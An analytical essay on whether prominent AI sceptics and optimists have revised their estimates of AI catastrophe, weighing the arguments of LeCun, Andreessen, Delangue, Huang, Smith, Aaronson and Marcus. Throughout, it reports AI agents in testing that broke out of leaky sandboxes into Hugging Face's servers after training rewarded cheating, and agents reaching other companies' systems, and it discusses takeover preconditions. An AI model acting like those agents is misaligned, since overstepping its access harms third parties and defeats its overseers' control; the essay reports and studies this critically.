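LeCun seems to have become more relaxed about controlling LLMs. In Seoul he said that developers can fine-tune them not to give dangerous answers. Fine-tuning can prevent many such answers, but getting a chatbot to refuse a question is easier than controlling an agent that works for days and can act on other people's computers.

LeCun's belief in gradual progress has barely changed. In 2023 he described alignment as "an iterative process of refinement" and expected customers and regulators to push for the removal of AI systems that misbehaved. In Seoul three years later, he said that AI develops gradually across many fields and repeated his turbojet comparison, saying that with proper safety standards, developing AI is safer than building a jet.

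Jets did become very safe, and few people in 1930 could have explained how they would. But engineers learned partly by investigating crashes and trying again, which humanity could not do after permanently losing control of an AI system. Gradual progress helps if the early failures are small and people notice them in time. The attack on Hugging Face was a fairly small failure and OpenAI did respond to it, which supports LeCun, but the response was slow.

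These premises are all about AI acting on its own. On people using AI as a weapon, LeCun has mostly relied on two other arguments. In 2023 he wrote that if AI can help "the bad guys", it can also help the good guys defend against them. He also pointed out that a chatbot might save a would-be terrorist some time finding instructions for a biological weapon, but the terrorist would still have to do difficult laboratory work. The second argument is stronger, although it weakens if AI gets better at guiding people through that work. The first depends on defence keeping up with attack. That is plausible for software, which a company can patch quickly, but less so for a disease, where defenders may have to produce a vaccine and get it to billions of people.

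LeCun would need to be very confident in his premises to justify the asteroid comparison. If someone eventually builds AI smarter than people, as he expects, a takeover would still require the system to seek power, its guardrails to fail, and people not to correct the problem in time. If each of these had a 10% chance and they were independent, the chance of all three would be 1 in 1,000. For the chance to be 1 in 1,000,000, each would have to be only 1% likely. As with the steps in Ng's calculation, they probably aren't independent, so even 1% each might not be low enough. It's hard to see how anyone could be that sure about an unfinished design.

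### Does his account of the Hugging Face attack support his conclusion?

LeCun told Forlini that the agents were "doing exactly what they've been asked to do". He said OpenAI was supposed to run them in sandboxes (sealed-off test environments), but the sandboxes were "leaky and horribly designed". He called the incidents "totally preventable" and said many AI labs don't understand cybersecurity.

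He is largely right about the sandboxes, and Forlini notes that an OpenAI safety researcher made a similar complaint about security that week. But alignment had also failed, as OpenAI itself concluded. The agents were doing what OpenAI had asked only in that they were trying to solve the test.

LeCun's description wouldn't be very reassuring even if it were completely accurate, because the agents did their damage without any wish to dominate. The attack may also illustrate the problem with writing objectives, since OpenAI's training had rewarded cheating.

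LeCun has a better defence: these agents were LLMs, which he had warned would be difficult to control. He can count the attack as support for his criticism of LLMs and as little evidence about objective-driven AI. This is consistent with what he said in 2023. But OpenAI and Anthropic are still building agents on LLMs, so his design can't protect anyone from the systems that companies are running now. For now, his confidence has to rest on his belief that LLMs will remain too limited to cause a catastrophe, and he has already made an exception for software, which the agents attacked.

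Also, even if the attack was preventable, people might not prevent the next one. In 2023 LeCun said that people just don't build a system once they realize it isn't safe. But at OpenAI, some staff saw signs of trouble in May, and the agents were still running in July.

Regulation might force companies to act sooner, but the kind LeCun favours probably wouldn't have prevented this attack. He wrote in 2023 that he supported regulating AI products but was "very much against" regulating research and development. The agents attacked Hugging Face during OpenAI's internal testing, which product rules probably wouldn't have covered. According to *Yann LeCun contro il CEO di Anthropic Dario Amodei* (De Agostini, 2026), LeCun worries less about extinction than about regulatory capture, in which dominant companies shape the rules to keep out smaller rivals.

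The US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, also blamed the attack on OpenAI's management. As Perfil points out, he and LeCun drew opposite conclusions. LeCun decided that there was nothing to fear, while Bessent decided that AI companies should answer for what their agents do. Bessent's conclusion follows more directly, because if bad management caused this attack, other badly managed companies could cause another one with more capable agents.

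## Have investors and company heads changed their near-zero estimates?

None of the investors and company heads with near-zero estimates seems to have publicly raised one, but there is limited evidence that their estimates stayed the same. Marc Andreessen gave his 0% estimate in March 2024 and doesn't seem to have repeated it. Clément Delangue, who runs Hugging Face, and Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker Nvidia, both gave figures in the autumn of 2026, after AI agents had attacked Hugging Face. Neither is known to have given an earlier figure for comparison.

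### Andreessen's argument that the fear is a category error

Andreessen published his essay "Why AI Will Save the World" on 6 June 2023. In it, he tried to answer five common worries about AI, including job losses and inequality, according to Guzman (2023) in *Marc Andreessen, the VC who famously said software will ‘eat the world’*. The first worry was that AI will kill everyone, which Andreessen called a category error, meaning a mistake about what kind of thing AI is.

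Andreessen argues that animals, including people, have motives for fighting and killing because they evolved in a struggle to survive, and that AI has no such history. He describes AI as mathematics and code, running on computers that people build, own and control. In his view, it isn't alive, so it has no goals or desires, and it is no more likely to come to life than a toaster is. He concludes that an AI can't decide to kill us.

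Andreessen thinks the fear is a category error, like worrying that a toaster will plot a murder. If he is right, the idea is confused rather than improbable and there is no probability to estimate, which explains how someone could arrive at exactly 0%. The number that compilers list for him comes from a New Yorker article published nine months after his essay. It adds little to the essay, since someone with that view would hardly give any other answer.

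However, the argument applies only to an AI that turns on people by itself. P(doom) also includes the risk that people use AI to cause a catastrophe, which they could do even if no AI ever wants anything. Andreessen needs a separate argument to get that part of the risk down to zero. He accepted one of the five worries, that AI makes it easier for people to commit cybercrime and do other harm. According to Guzman, he answered that people can also use AI for defence, for example by countering fake content with systems that verify who someone is and whether a video is real. LeCun gives the same answer to misuse, and it has the same weakness when the threat is a disease.

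### Does an AI need to want anything to do harm?

The main reply to Andreessen is that "wanting" can mean either feeling a desire or steering towards a result and adjusting when something gets in the way. A heat-seeking missile feels no desire to hit an aircraft, but it still endangers the pilot because it turns when the aircraft turns.

Unlike a toaster, which doesn't want anything in either sense, an AI agent has goals in the second sense. Companies sell agents because a customer can supply a goal and the agent will work out the steps. The danger doesn't depend on AI systems having feelings, and Andreessen may well be right that they have none.

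The best-known illustration is the paper clip maximizer, a thought experiment in which someone asks an AI to make as many paper clips as possible. MIT Technology Review's *Meta’s AI leaders want you to know fears over AI existential risk* (2023) explained that the AI does what it was asked, but in ways that end up harming people. It doesn't have to come alive or resent anyone to do this. Yann LeCun told the magazine that the idea of an AI turning the universe into paper clips was "just insane". The example is extravagant, but the same thing can happen on a smaller scale, as when agents trying to pass a test broke into Hugging Face in July 2026.

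Andreessen's point about evolution has a similar weakness. Evolution gave people their drives, but training also selects behaviour. Developers repeatedly adjust an AI system so that whatever scored well becomes more common. If cheating scores well, the system may learn to cheat, even though nobody wanted it to. Training needn't produce anything like an animal's fear of death, but it can produce persistent behaviour that the developers didn't choose.

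Someone defending Andreessen could say that all of this describes a faulty machine that people own and can switch off, which has been true in every incident so far. But that is a different argument from the one about category errors. Whether people can keep control of a machine is a question of fact that depends on how capable it is and how closely they watch it, since they can own a system without knowing what it is doing.

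If the reply is right, the fact that machines aren't alive doesn't justify an estimate of zero. But the reply doesn't show that a catastrophe is likely, because an AI with an ordinary goal would still need abilities far beyond those of current systems to kill everyone. Someone could accept the reply and still put the chance at 1 in 10,000.

Andreessen's category-error argument can't be tested, because no incident, not even an agent breaking into a server, could count against the claim that AI isn't alive. In his essay, he made the same complaint about people who fear AI, saying that they have no testable hypothesis and can't say what would prove them wrong. A prediction that people will keep control is easier to test, and the July attack is at least some evidence about it.

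### What Andreessen said in 2026

Andreessen kept talking about AI in public, and by 2026 he was also advising President Trump on science and technology. Three of his conversations that year came close to the subject of catastrophe, but their published summaries contain no probability estimate.

Marc Andreessen's closest statement on this question is in a podcast that his firm, Andreessen Horowitz, reposted in April. According to a16z's *Marc Andreessen on AI Winters and Agent Breakthroughs* (2026), he discussed coding agents and AI that improves itself, and argued that the "messy reality of 8 billion people" will make change slower than both utopians and doomers expect.

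Unlike the argument in his essay, this one is about speed. It is a good argument about jobs and hospitals, where new technology has to wait for people to retrain, sign contracts and change the rules. It is much weaker about catastrophe, because a dangerous system doesn't need 8 billion people to adopt it. The agents that attacked Hugging Face did so from inside one company's tests. Someone who thinks the doomers are wrong about the pace could still think they are right about where AI is heading. Andreessen presumably doesn't think that, but his remark about pace isn't a restatement of his 0% estimate.

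In May, Andreessen appeared on Joe Rogan's podcast (Andreessen and Rogan 2026, *Marc Andreessen on AI, California, and the Future of America*), where they discussed agents, medicine, surveillance, China and Californian wealth taxes, among other topics. Andreessen said that AI's long-term impact would be overwhelmingly positive, and that it would add to people's abilities more than it would replace them. The fears listed in the summary are about unemployment, surveillance, censorship and centralized power.

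He still sounds as optimistic as he did in 2023. But his optimism doesn't imply a particular p(doom), since a person could expect AI to be overwhelmingly good for the world and still see a 1% or 2% chance of disaster.

In the third conversation, the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a think tank in Washington, hosted Andreessen on 25 June for an episode called "Beyond P(doom)". The "settled question" in the episode is whether AI will transform the world, not whether it will cause catastrophe (CSIS, 2026). The episode was meant to go on to who bears the burden of that transformation and whether institutions can absorb the disruption. *Beyond P(doom)* covered productivity, export controls, data centres, energy and competition with China (Andreessen and Girishankar, 2026). Andreessen said that many of the biggest obstacles to progress come from regulation, policy and infrastructure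 rather than from the technology itself.

He was already writing about jobs, regulation and China in 2023, so his later focus on them doesn't show that he has dropped extinction in their favour. According to Guzman's report on the 2023 essay, he dismissed fears about jobs, warned against rules that only wealthy companies could meet, and called for the West to beat China to "absolute global dominance" in AI. The essay also dealt with extinction, which the summary of his later conversation doesn't mention. He may consider that argument finished, or his hosts may not have asked. He may also have mentioned it in passing, since a summary of a long conversation leaves most of it out.

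Andreessen's outcome is therefore *no later statement found* rather than *dropped*, because there is no sign that anyone asked him for a new figure.

All three conversations also took place before the July attack, in which agents broke into another company's servers. Even if he had told Rogan that the chance was zero, that wouldn't show what he thought after the attack. He doesn't seem to have commented publicly on extinction since then.

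His silence is weak evidence about his current view. In Stratechery's *An Interview with Marc Andreessen about AI*, recorded a few weeks after his essay came out, he agreed that he comes and goes from public debate. He said that people who run or invest in companies face consequences for what they say, and that he has to wait until his opinion is "palatable for the people who rely on me". So he might be quiet because he has changed his mind, because he hasn't and sees nothing to add, or because the moment is awkward. The statements he does make also call for some caution, because they too had to be palatable to those people.

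### Delangue's estimate after the attack on his own company

Delangue had good reason to think about the July 2026 attack, since the agents ran code on his company's servers. IT之家's *Hugging Face CEO 称 AI“末日风险”接近于零，真正危险来自闭门造车* reported that, at a WIRED event in Miami on 5 November 2026, he put the probability of AI causing human extinction "close to zero".

This shows that a well-informed person can hold a near-zero estimate after the attack. His estimate may still have changed, because there is no earlier number to compare it with. Even after a 500-fold rise from 0.001% to 0.5%, he could have described it as close to zero.

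The closest thing to an earlier statement is an interview from shortly before the attack, Observer's *Why Hugging Face CEO Clément Delangue Turned Down Half a Billion Dollars*. Delangue said that people who ask whether AI will destroy the world are asking the wrong question. He blamed science fiction and a habit of projecting human motives onto software and then panicking about them. He thought existential risk was worth studying but shouldn't crowd out attention to bias, misinformation and the disruption of work. His attitude in November sounds much the same, so he probably didn't change his mind much.

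Delangue's point about human motives is a milder version of Andreessen's category-error argument. The reply to both is that a system can do harm without having human motives. But Delangue still sees a reason to study the danger, and there would be none if it were simply a confusion about what AI is.

Whether the risk of extinction from AI is worth studying depends on how close to zero it is. Joelle Pineau, then Meta's vice president of AI research, told MIT Technology Review in 2023 that a rational discussion of risk usually involves multiplying the probability of an outcome by its cost. She complained that people worried about extinction had "essentially put an infinite cost" on it, which made it impossible to discuss anything else. She is right that an infinite cost makes the calculation useless, because multiplying it by any probability above zero gives infinity.

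But we can use a finite loss by counting only the roughly 8 billion people alive today. The expected loss is then 8 million lives at a probability of 1 in 1,000, and 800 at Andrew Ng's 1 in 10,000,000. Most people would call both probabilities close to zero, but the first would justify an enormous effort to reduce the risk, while the second would rank AI below many ordinary hazards. It's unclear from Delangue's phrase which he means.

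In Miami he also argued that the main risk comes from a few large companies developing the most advanced models in secret. He wants many more developers to build, inspect and improve models in public so that they can keep one another in check. In an earlier profile, he told TIME that open platforms like his were a counterweight to big companies, and that Hugging Face could enforce community standards to stop harmful models from spreading.

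The July attack gives him some support. It came from a closed lab, and the public learned about it because Hugging Face disclosed it. If outsiders had been able to inspect OpenAI's tests, they might have noticed the trouble earlier.

Openness lets more people create dangers as well as spot them. Hugging Face now has over 20 million AI developers, according to IT之家, up from about 18 million in September. Most of them will never build anything that could hurt many people. But once a developer has published a powerful model's weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves), others can copy them and remove the safeguards, and no platform can take those copies back. For openness to reduce the risk overall, the people checking for dangers have to stay ahead of everyone who is careless or malicious. That's plausible for today's models, but less so for a model that could help someone make a biological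 weapon.

Delangue's argument that secretive companies are the main danger identifies a source of risk but doesn't show that the risk is small. If he is right and those companies keep building the most advanced models in secret, that is a reason to worry. His near-zero estimate has to rest on his other argument, that people are projecting human motives onto software, or on a belief that even a badly run company couldn't cause an extinction.

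### Huang's 0% by 2030

Huang's estimate looks like the boldest. He told CBS News in September 2026 that "2030 is not going to be the end of the world" and that there was a "0 per cent chance" of it. Eastern Eye reported in *Nvidia’s Jensen Huang says there is a zero per cent chance AI* that he was responding to warnings from people such as Jacob Coxon, who had written that the people building AI believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade.

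The 2030 date came from the warning, so it doesn't necessarily mean Huang is less confident about 2040, and it would be a mistake to treat it as a hedge. Leaving the date out would also misrepresent him. Hindustan Times' *‘0 per cent chance’* opened by reporting, with no end date, that Huang had said AI doesn't pose an extinction risk to humanity, and then quoted what he said about 2030. Someone compiling p(doom) estimates who read only the first sentence could list his as 0%, next to Andreessen's.

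Huang's estimate only runs to the end of 2030, which matters when comparing him with people who are worried. Evan Hubinger of Anthropic put the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade at over 10%. Spread evenly over the ten years, 10% would put a little over 4% before the end of 2030, so the two men would disagree sharply. But Hubinger may expect most of the danger to come later, when the systems are more capable. In that case, their estimates for the period to 2030 could be fairly close even if they disagree widely about the years after it.

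Huang said the warnings were "not grounded in science", but a probability of zero is no better grounded. He also called it irresponsible to scare people. That may be a good reason to word the warnings carefully, but it doesn't make them less likely to be true.

His more substantial argument is that AI safety is an engineering problem, and that companies shouldn't release a product until they are confident it is safe. This is sensible, but like the product rules LeCun favours, it probably wouldn't have prevented the July attack, which happened during testing. Eastern Eye reports that Google's Gemini also got into the systems of three real companies during tests before it stopped. These incidents are far from extinction, as Eastern Eye points out, so they don't refute a claim about 2030, but they suggest that the engineering was less mature than Huang's confidence implies.

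Like Delangue, Huang can't be classed as *unchanged* or *revised*. Hindustan Times reports that he has said on various occasions that people can manage AI safely, but that isn't an earlier estimate of catastrophe. Someone could believe this and still see a 3% chance that people will mismanage AI. He gave his first figure, which covers a short period, two months after the July attack.

Delangue's and Huang's views are also not quite independent, because the two men had closely linked commercial interests by the time Delangue spoke in Miami. Nvidia had announced in September that it would buy Hugging Face for $12.93 billion.

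### Opposing a slowdown is not an estimate

In the same interview, Huang said that "we should go as fast as we can, irrespective of anyone else". He argued that existing laws on cybersecurity and liability already apply to AI, and that some of the technology leaders asking for more regulation might have "ulterior reasons". These are opinions about policy, and people who disagree widely about the probability of an AI catastrophe can share them, so they are not further evidence of a near-zero estimate.

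Someone who puts the chance of catastrophe at 10% might oppose a slowdown because they expect a less careful rival to take the lead, while someone who puts it at 0.001% might want strict rules because of fraud or discrimination. Delangue and Huang gave similar-sounding estimates but talk about regulation quite differently. Huang is against new rules, while Delangue told Observer that one advantage of open models is that they let everyone examine, understand and regulate the technology.

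Huang's point about existing laws has some bearing on the probability of catastrophe, because a company that expects to pay for the damage it causes will take more care. That should prevent some accidents, including small ones that might otherwise have grown. But liability works best when someone survives to sue, and the threat of a lawsuit is no further deterrent against an outcome that would destroy the company, the court and the victims together.

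Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, and David Sacks, an investor whom Trump chose as his White House adviser on AI, are also often named as opponents of the alarm about AI. To tell whether either has changed his estimate, we would need statements from two different years about the chance of a catastrophe. Their support for building AI quickly or regulating it lightly doesn't tell us how likely they think a catastrophe is, so their estimates remain unclassified.

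## Which people with low estimates have raised them, and what moved them?

The clearest case is Noah Smith, an economist who writes the blog Noahpinion. In late 2025 he put the chance that AI causes human extinction at 0.1%. By March 2026 he gave about a 10% chance that it causes either extinction or the collapse of civilization. He changed his mind because he thought coding agents made it easier for one person to cause a pandemic.

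The estimate attributed to the computer scientist Scott Aaronson is also much higher than it was in 2023, but most of the increase seems to come from a broader definition of doom. There seems to be no well-known case of a senior industry scientist or investor publicly raising a near-zero estimate.

### Smith's early case against worrying

In *LLMs are not going to destroy the human race*, Smith (2023) argued that there was "no plausible mechanism" by which large language models could end humanity. He listed six ways that people could die out fairly quickly, including nuclear war, bioweapons and extermination by robots, and asked how a language model could cause each one. He said it couldn't launch missiles or steer robots, because it only produced text on request. It might teach a terrorist how to make a weapon, but only by repeating material that a determined person could find anyway. It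 might talk people into destroying themselves, but cults and despots already do that.

Smith also wrote that AGI might kill us if anyone ever built it. His post therefore dismissed the danger from only one kind of AI and is weak evidence of his overall p(doom). Some readers complained that hardly anyone who worked on AI safety had claimed that the chatbots of 2023 would kill everyone.

Smith's views from late 2025 are a better starting point. In *My thoughts on AI safety*, Smith (2025) wrote on 15 December that he was "not very afraid" of superintelligent AI destroying humanity, although he knew of no law of the universe that ruled it out. He then debated the subject with Liron Shapira, who hosts the podcast Doom Debates and puts his own p(doom) at about 50%. Play Podcasts' *Doom Debates!* dates the episode to 5 January 2026. The 0.1% figure comes from Shapira's summary of that debate. Smith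 answered "Right" when Shapira repeated the figure to him in March.

### What changed his mind

Early in 2026, Smith explained in *Updated thoughts on AI risk* why he had suddenly begun to sound so gloomy. His rabbit had been ill, but he had also become much more worried about AI killing people. In 2023, he had overlooked that language models could act as well as talk by writing and running computer code. Code is a language too, and AI can learn it more easily than most languages because it can check whether a program works.

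Smith considered three disasters. He thought a robot takeover was some way off, because robots are still crude and AI needs people to mine minerals and build chips. He also imagined a famine, in which AI-written software stops running the world's farm machinery after people have forgotten how to fix it. He thought people could probably use a rival AI to repair the damage. He worried most about the third disaster, in which a person gets around an AI's safeguards and uses it to create and release a deadly virus.

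Smith gave a more general version of the argument in Shapira's *This Top Economist's P(Doom) Just Shot Up 10x!*, released on 17 March. He expects AI to develop from a chatbot into a genie, an extremely capable agent that carries out other people's wishes and has no stable goals of its own. He expects it then to become a god, a superintelligence with its own goals.

Smith thinks the genie is more dangerous than the god because it obeys whoever gets hold of it. He thinks a god would have very little reason to kill us, and he expects a mind that advanced to prefer peaceful coexistence. He was surprised that agents could become far more powerful, and work unsupervised for far longer, while staying obedient.

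Because the malice comes from a person, this argument avoids most of the dispute with Andreessen and LeCun about whether machines can want things. Its weak point is the step from software to biology. The evidence that moved Smith was about coding, where agents had improved dramatically within a few months. His biological evidence was older. He cited a test of difficult laboratory troubleshooting on which OpenAI's o3 model scored 43.8%, while PhD-level virologists averaged 22.1% in their own specialties. TIME had reported that result almost a year earlier, when Smith's estimate was still 0.1%. Better agents make it more believable that an AI could organize a complicated project, but they don't show that the biology would work.

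### How much of the tenfold rise is real?

Smith said yes when Shapira asked whether the new figure was roughly ten times higher. Whether he is right depends on which event the two figures describe.

| Event | Earlier estimate | March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Extinction because of AI | 0.1% | No separate figure |
| Collapse of civilization because of AI | Perhaps 1%, as he recalled it in March | About 10%, together with extinction |
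| Either one, caused by a superintelligence | The same 0.1% and 1% | "Pretty much" the same |

The fair comparison is between 1% and 10%, a tenfold rise. Comparing 0.1% with 10% would give a hundredfold rise, but the 0.1% is for extinction alone and the 10% includes collapse. Even the tenfold rise is uncertain, because Smith only gave the 1% figure in March, when he was recalling what he would have said.

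Nobody knows how far Smith's estimate of extinction has risen. When Shapira suggested about 5% for a disaster from which people could never rebuild, Smith replied that he didn't have "a good enough handle" on it to give a useful number. His p(doom) depends on that number, because a collapse that people recovered from wouldn't be an existential catastrophe. Smith does think survivors might never rebuild, so some of the 10% belongs in his p(doom), but he hasn't said how much.

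His opinion of superintelligence barely changed. If a survey had asked him only about an AI deciding on its own to kill everyone, he would presumably have given almost the same answer in March as in December.

In the interview, Shapira also asked Smith what figure he would have given a year earlier, and Smith answered, "Well, probably about ten percent, I think." Shapira said he had thought they were announcing a big update.

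Smith then clarified that he would have reached 10% a year earlier if someone had told him what agents would be like. On that reading, his estimate did change, because at the time he didn't have that information and didn't believe the 10%. Shapira next asked him to imagine that he had thought through every argument a year earlier, without knowing how good agents would get. A number would have shown how much of the change came from new evidence and how much from thinking about a scenario he had neglected, but Smith didn't give one.

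The agents probably changed his mind, though it's hard to say by how much. He later agreed with Shapira's suggestion that he had been too focused on superintelligence to take engineered viruses seriously. That could mean the 0.1% was never an estimate of the total risk, and that in 2026 he only added a part he had left out. But bioweapons were on his list in 2023, and early in 2026 he wrote that AI bioterrorism was "still" his top worry. He evidently knew about the scenario and hadn't thought it likely enough to affect his number.

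The 10% figure also has very weak support. Smith told Shapira that he had asked several leading AI models for an estimate. Their first answers were about 1.5%, and he "badgered" them with further considerations until they reached 10%. A chatbot's estimate isn't much independent evidence if it changes under pressure, especially when the person applying the pressure has already chosen the direction.

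He also looked at a 2023 study of forecasters, whose answers clustered around 0% and 10%, and concluded that we should act as if the 10% group were right. That is a sensible precaution, but it isn't quite a belief that the probability is 10%. Someone who trusted the two groups equally would estimate about 5%.

Smith's change still counts as a *revised* estimate because he gave a higher figure for roughly the same event. It's probably best read as a move from "small" to "not small". He told Shapira that a couple of years earlier he would have said people were about as scared as they should be, but that he now thought they weren't scared enough.

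### Why rogue agents lower his estimate

Smith says he becomes *less* worried when he sees an AI agent go off track. He told Shapira that his main fear is a malicious person with an obedient AI, so an AI that sometimes disobeys seems safer to him. He compared such an AI to Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer whose refusal to trust a false missile warning may have prevented a nuclear war.

His other reason is that small failures warn people. Smith thinks institutions rarely act on a danger until they have seen a minor version of it. The American authorities, for example, didn't watch fertilizer purchases closely until Timothy McVeigh had used fertilizer in a bombing, although anyone could have foreseen the risk. Smith had always most feared an AI that became powerful enough to destroy civilization at the first attempt, before anyone understood the danger.

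The attack on Hugging Face, four months after the interview came out, fits his second reason fairly well, since it was a small failure that prompted a response, though a slow one. It doesn't fit the first reason. Petrov made the world safer by declining to do something harmful, whereas the agents in July kept working towards the goal they had been given and ignored the limits on how to reach it. An agent like that would be useful to a terrorist. Their behaviour should also raise the probability of Smith's second scenario, in which an agent misunderstands an instruction and causes a catastrophe by accident. An AI that disobeys by refusing a harmful order is therefore much more reassuring than one that disobeys by breaking into a server.

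### Claus Wilke's objection

Smith told Shapira that he would bring his estimate back down if someone showed him that engineering such a virus will always be extremely hard, or that people can't easily get round an agent's safeguards. Claus Wilke, a scientist who has designed viruses on computers and develops AI for designing proteins, makes the first argument. Belshaw quotes Wilke's reply to Smith at length in *AI-engineered superviruses probably aren't going to kill us all any time soon*.

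Wilke accepts that somebody may eventually do some harm with an AI-designed biological agent, but he disputes the scale. He thinks an attack that killed a couple of thousand people would be terrible but not an existential threat, and he is "quite confident" that for at least another few decades we needn't worry about one that kills millions.

Wilke argues that viruses generally face a trade-off between how lethal they are and how easily they spread. Bird flu, for example, causes more severe disease than ordinary flu but hasn't started a pandemic among people. He sees no reason to think an AI could overcome that trade-off through reasoning, because scientists haven't done the basic research, which would require long and expensive experiments.

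This is a strong reply to Smith because it identifies a difference that the analogy with coding leaves out. An agent can test a program in seconds and try again, whereas a biological experiment takes time, money and a laboratory. But it is an argument about delay, and Smith expects laboratories to become highly automated, which would speed up the experiments Wilke says are necessary. Wilke's "few decades" also does not cover most of the century.

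Wilke also argues that the pandemic virus that would kill the most people would be much milder than people imagine. According to Belshaw's extracts, he thinks Covid was close to the worst case, because it killed millions but was mild enough that many people ignored it and passed it on. He doubts that a designed virus could do more damage.

This is less convincing. Smith mentions the Black Death and the spread of smallpox among Native Americans, both of which killed a far larger share of the people they reached than Covid did. Those populations had no vaccines or modern medicine, so that comparison isn't fair either, but it does suggest that Covid isn't the upper limit on how deadly a pandemic can be.

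Wilke also remarks that frightening people sells Substack subscriptions, unlike sensible public health advice. Smith does have paying subscribers, but he gave those same readers a reassuring view of superintelligence only two months earlier, so a commercial motive doesn't explain why he changed his view.

Smith admits that he isn't an expert in biology, and Wilke's objection should probably carry a lot of weight with other non-experts. Suppose a reader thinks there is an 80% chance that Wilke is right, and would accept Smith's old estimate of 1% if Wilke is right and his new estimate of 10% if Wilke is wrong. The reader's combined estimate is 0.8 × 1% + 0.2 × 10%, or 2.8%. That is well below Smith's new estimate but still nearly three times what he remembers believing before, so an expert's objection can remove most of the rise without removing all of it. These inputs are only illustrative.

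### Scott Aaronson's 2% and 5–50%

Aaronson, a theoretical computer scientist at the University of Texas at Austin, never held a near-zero estimate. In March 2023, an essay by the blogger Scott Alexander listed the estimates of people concerned about AI, and Aaronson's 2% was the lowest (SSC Podcast, 2023).

Alexander listed the 2% without saying what it was the probability of. The figure seems to come from Aaronson's blog post *Why am I not terrified of AI?*, where he explained why he wasn't fully on board with the "Orthodox AI doom scenario", in which an unaligned AI uses self-replicating nanobots to turn everyone to goo. The 2% appears to have been his estimate for a fairly specific event: the race to build generative AI playing a central part in causing human extinction.

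Compilers now list Aaronson at 5–50%, dated 27 October 2026. The range depends on the definition of doom. It also covers "all kinds of scenarios where humans doom themselves" and AI plays a causal role, which could include a war or a pandemic that people start with AI's help.

Aaronson's estimate of extinction risk rose from 2% in 2023 to perhaps 5%. The later figure is the bottom of his range, which is the best match for extinction. The 50% presumably goes with the broadest definition, which he wasn't using in 2023, so comparing it with the 2% would exaggerate the rise. Even some of the smaller rise could come from the wording, because it is easier for AI to play a causal role in a disaster than a central one.

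His change is therefore *qualified* rather than *revised*. He may well be somewhat more worried than before, but the two figures aren't enough to establish that. Much of the spread in the 5–50% range comes from asking different questions, so it isn't a margin of error around one estimate.

Smith's and Aaronson's higher estimates both include disasters that people cause with AI. Neither man seems to have changed his mind much about the chance of an AI turning on humanity by itself. A critic who has argued only against an AI takeover could therefore agree with both of them without revising that argument, although he would need to add the risk of misuse to his estimate.

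### Have any leading scientists or investors made the same change?

Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio are the best-known scientists to have become alarmed, but neither seems to have stated a near-zero figure before 2023. The closest thing is LeCun's disputed account of their views. They were presumably less worried when they were saying less about it, but a scientist who hasn't thought much about a risk has no estimate of it, rather than a tiny one. Hinton's later figures, like Christiano's, could be mistaken for a change in his estimate. In June 2024 he told METR, a group that evaluates AI systems, that his own impression was over 50%, but that he came down to 10–20% after taking everything into account.

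Shapira, the host of Doom Debates, reports that two other guests raised their estimates. According to the episode descriptions on Play Podcasts, Michael Levitt, a Stanford professor and Nobel laureate, arrived in December 2025 as an optimist and updated his beliefs during the conversation. The political streamer Destiny raised his p(doom) at the end of a February 2026 episode, and compilers of p(doom) estimates now list him at 5%. Neither description gives an earlier number, and Shapira called Destiny "agnostic", so neither man can count as having abandoned a near-zero estimate.

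LeCun and the investors and company heads haven't publicly raised their estimates, but lesser-known people in the industry may have. People who compile these estimates usually show only each person's latest number, so a rise from 0.5% to 5% could easily go unnoticed. Some people who were already worried have raised theirs by more. Dan Hendrycks, who runs the Center for AI Safety, is listed at over 80%, up from about 20% two years earlier.

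Shapira is probably the person best placed to judge how unusual Smith's change was. He runs his show to convince people that AI threatens human extinction, and he puts his successes in the episode titles. Play Podcasts listed 167 episodes by June 2026, and many guests came on to argue that the risk was small. Shapira still thanked Smith for doing "something almost nobody ever does".

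## Have any critics added dates or conditions, or stopped giving a probability?

A few critics have added dates, but none has clearly withdrawn a near-zero estimate. The psychologist Gary Marcus raised his estimate from near zero to about 3% in July 2025, and in September 2026 he denied that AI would kill everyone by 2030. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor refuse to give a probability, but they never gave one before. Andrew Ng and Grady Booch gave their estimates in 2023, and it's unclear whether they still hold them.

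### Gary Marcus's rise to 3%

Marcus, a professor emeritus at New York University and a persistent critic of large language models, changed his estimate eight months before Noah Smith did, and said so plainly.

| Date | What Marcus said | Event and period |
|---|---|---|
| June 2023 | "I don't know" | Extinction, no period |
| May 2025 | "Vanishingly unlikely", as he recalled it in July | Extinction, no period |
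| July 2025 | "Maybe 3%" | P(doom), no period |
| 10 September 2026 | It won't happen | AI kills everyone by 2030 |
| 5 October 2026 | AI will cost lives | Some deaths, no period |

In 2023 Marcus signed the open letter calling for a pause in AI development but not the later statement on extinction, CGTN's *ChatGPT's human extinction threat 'overblown'* (2023) reported. He asked why people who believed in an existential risk were working on the technology at all. He was worried about misuse, and in Briefly's *Human extinction threat 'overblown' says AI sage Marcus*, he imagined that people might use AI to cause chaos in the markets, a country might blame Russia, and the dispute might end in nuclear war. He was unsure whether anything like that could lead to extinction.

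Marcus was more definite by May 2025, when he debated Liron Shapira on Doom Debates. According to Shapira, in *Gary Marcus vs. Liron Shapira*, they argued over whether p(doom) was about 50% or less than 1%. Marcus thought AI would probably cause some kind of catastrophe, but that people were too resourceful, genetically diverse and spread out for it to kill them all.

Two months later, in *Why my p(doom) has risen, dramatically*, Marcus put his estimate at "maybe 3% now". He raised it after Elon Musk's company xAI unveiled its Grok 4 model on 9 July 2025. Musk said that AI would most likely be good for humanity, but that even if it wasn't, he would "at least like to be alive to see it happen". Meanwhile, Grok was producing antisemitic and sexually violent text, and xAI spent days trying to stop it. Marcus thought the company's explanation suggested that a few small changes had caused huge,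 unforeseen effects, and that xAI was aligning its models by trial and error.

Marcus considered this alongside Musk's devoted followers, his influence over governments and his plans for tens of billions of robots. He concluded that someone so powerful and careless might accidentally spread a badly controlled AI around the world.

Marcus and Smith raised their estimates for different reasons. Smith was impressed by how capable AI agents had become. Marcus still thought Grok was far from AGI and hardly smart enough to plan world domination, but he had lost some confidence in the people running AI companies. A critic who expects AI to stay limited for decades could therefore raise their estimate for Marcus's reason without giving up that view.

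His change counts as a *revised* estimate, from near-zero to low. The size of the change is unclear because "vanishingly unlikely" could mean 0.1% or one in a million. He may also have been estimating a slightly different event. In May he meant literal extinction, but he ended the July post by warning of an AI that causes "significant harm to the world", a much less severe outcome. If his 3% includes some harm short of extinction, his estimate of extinction rose by less.

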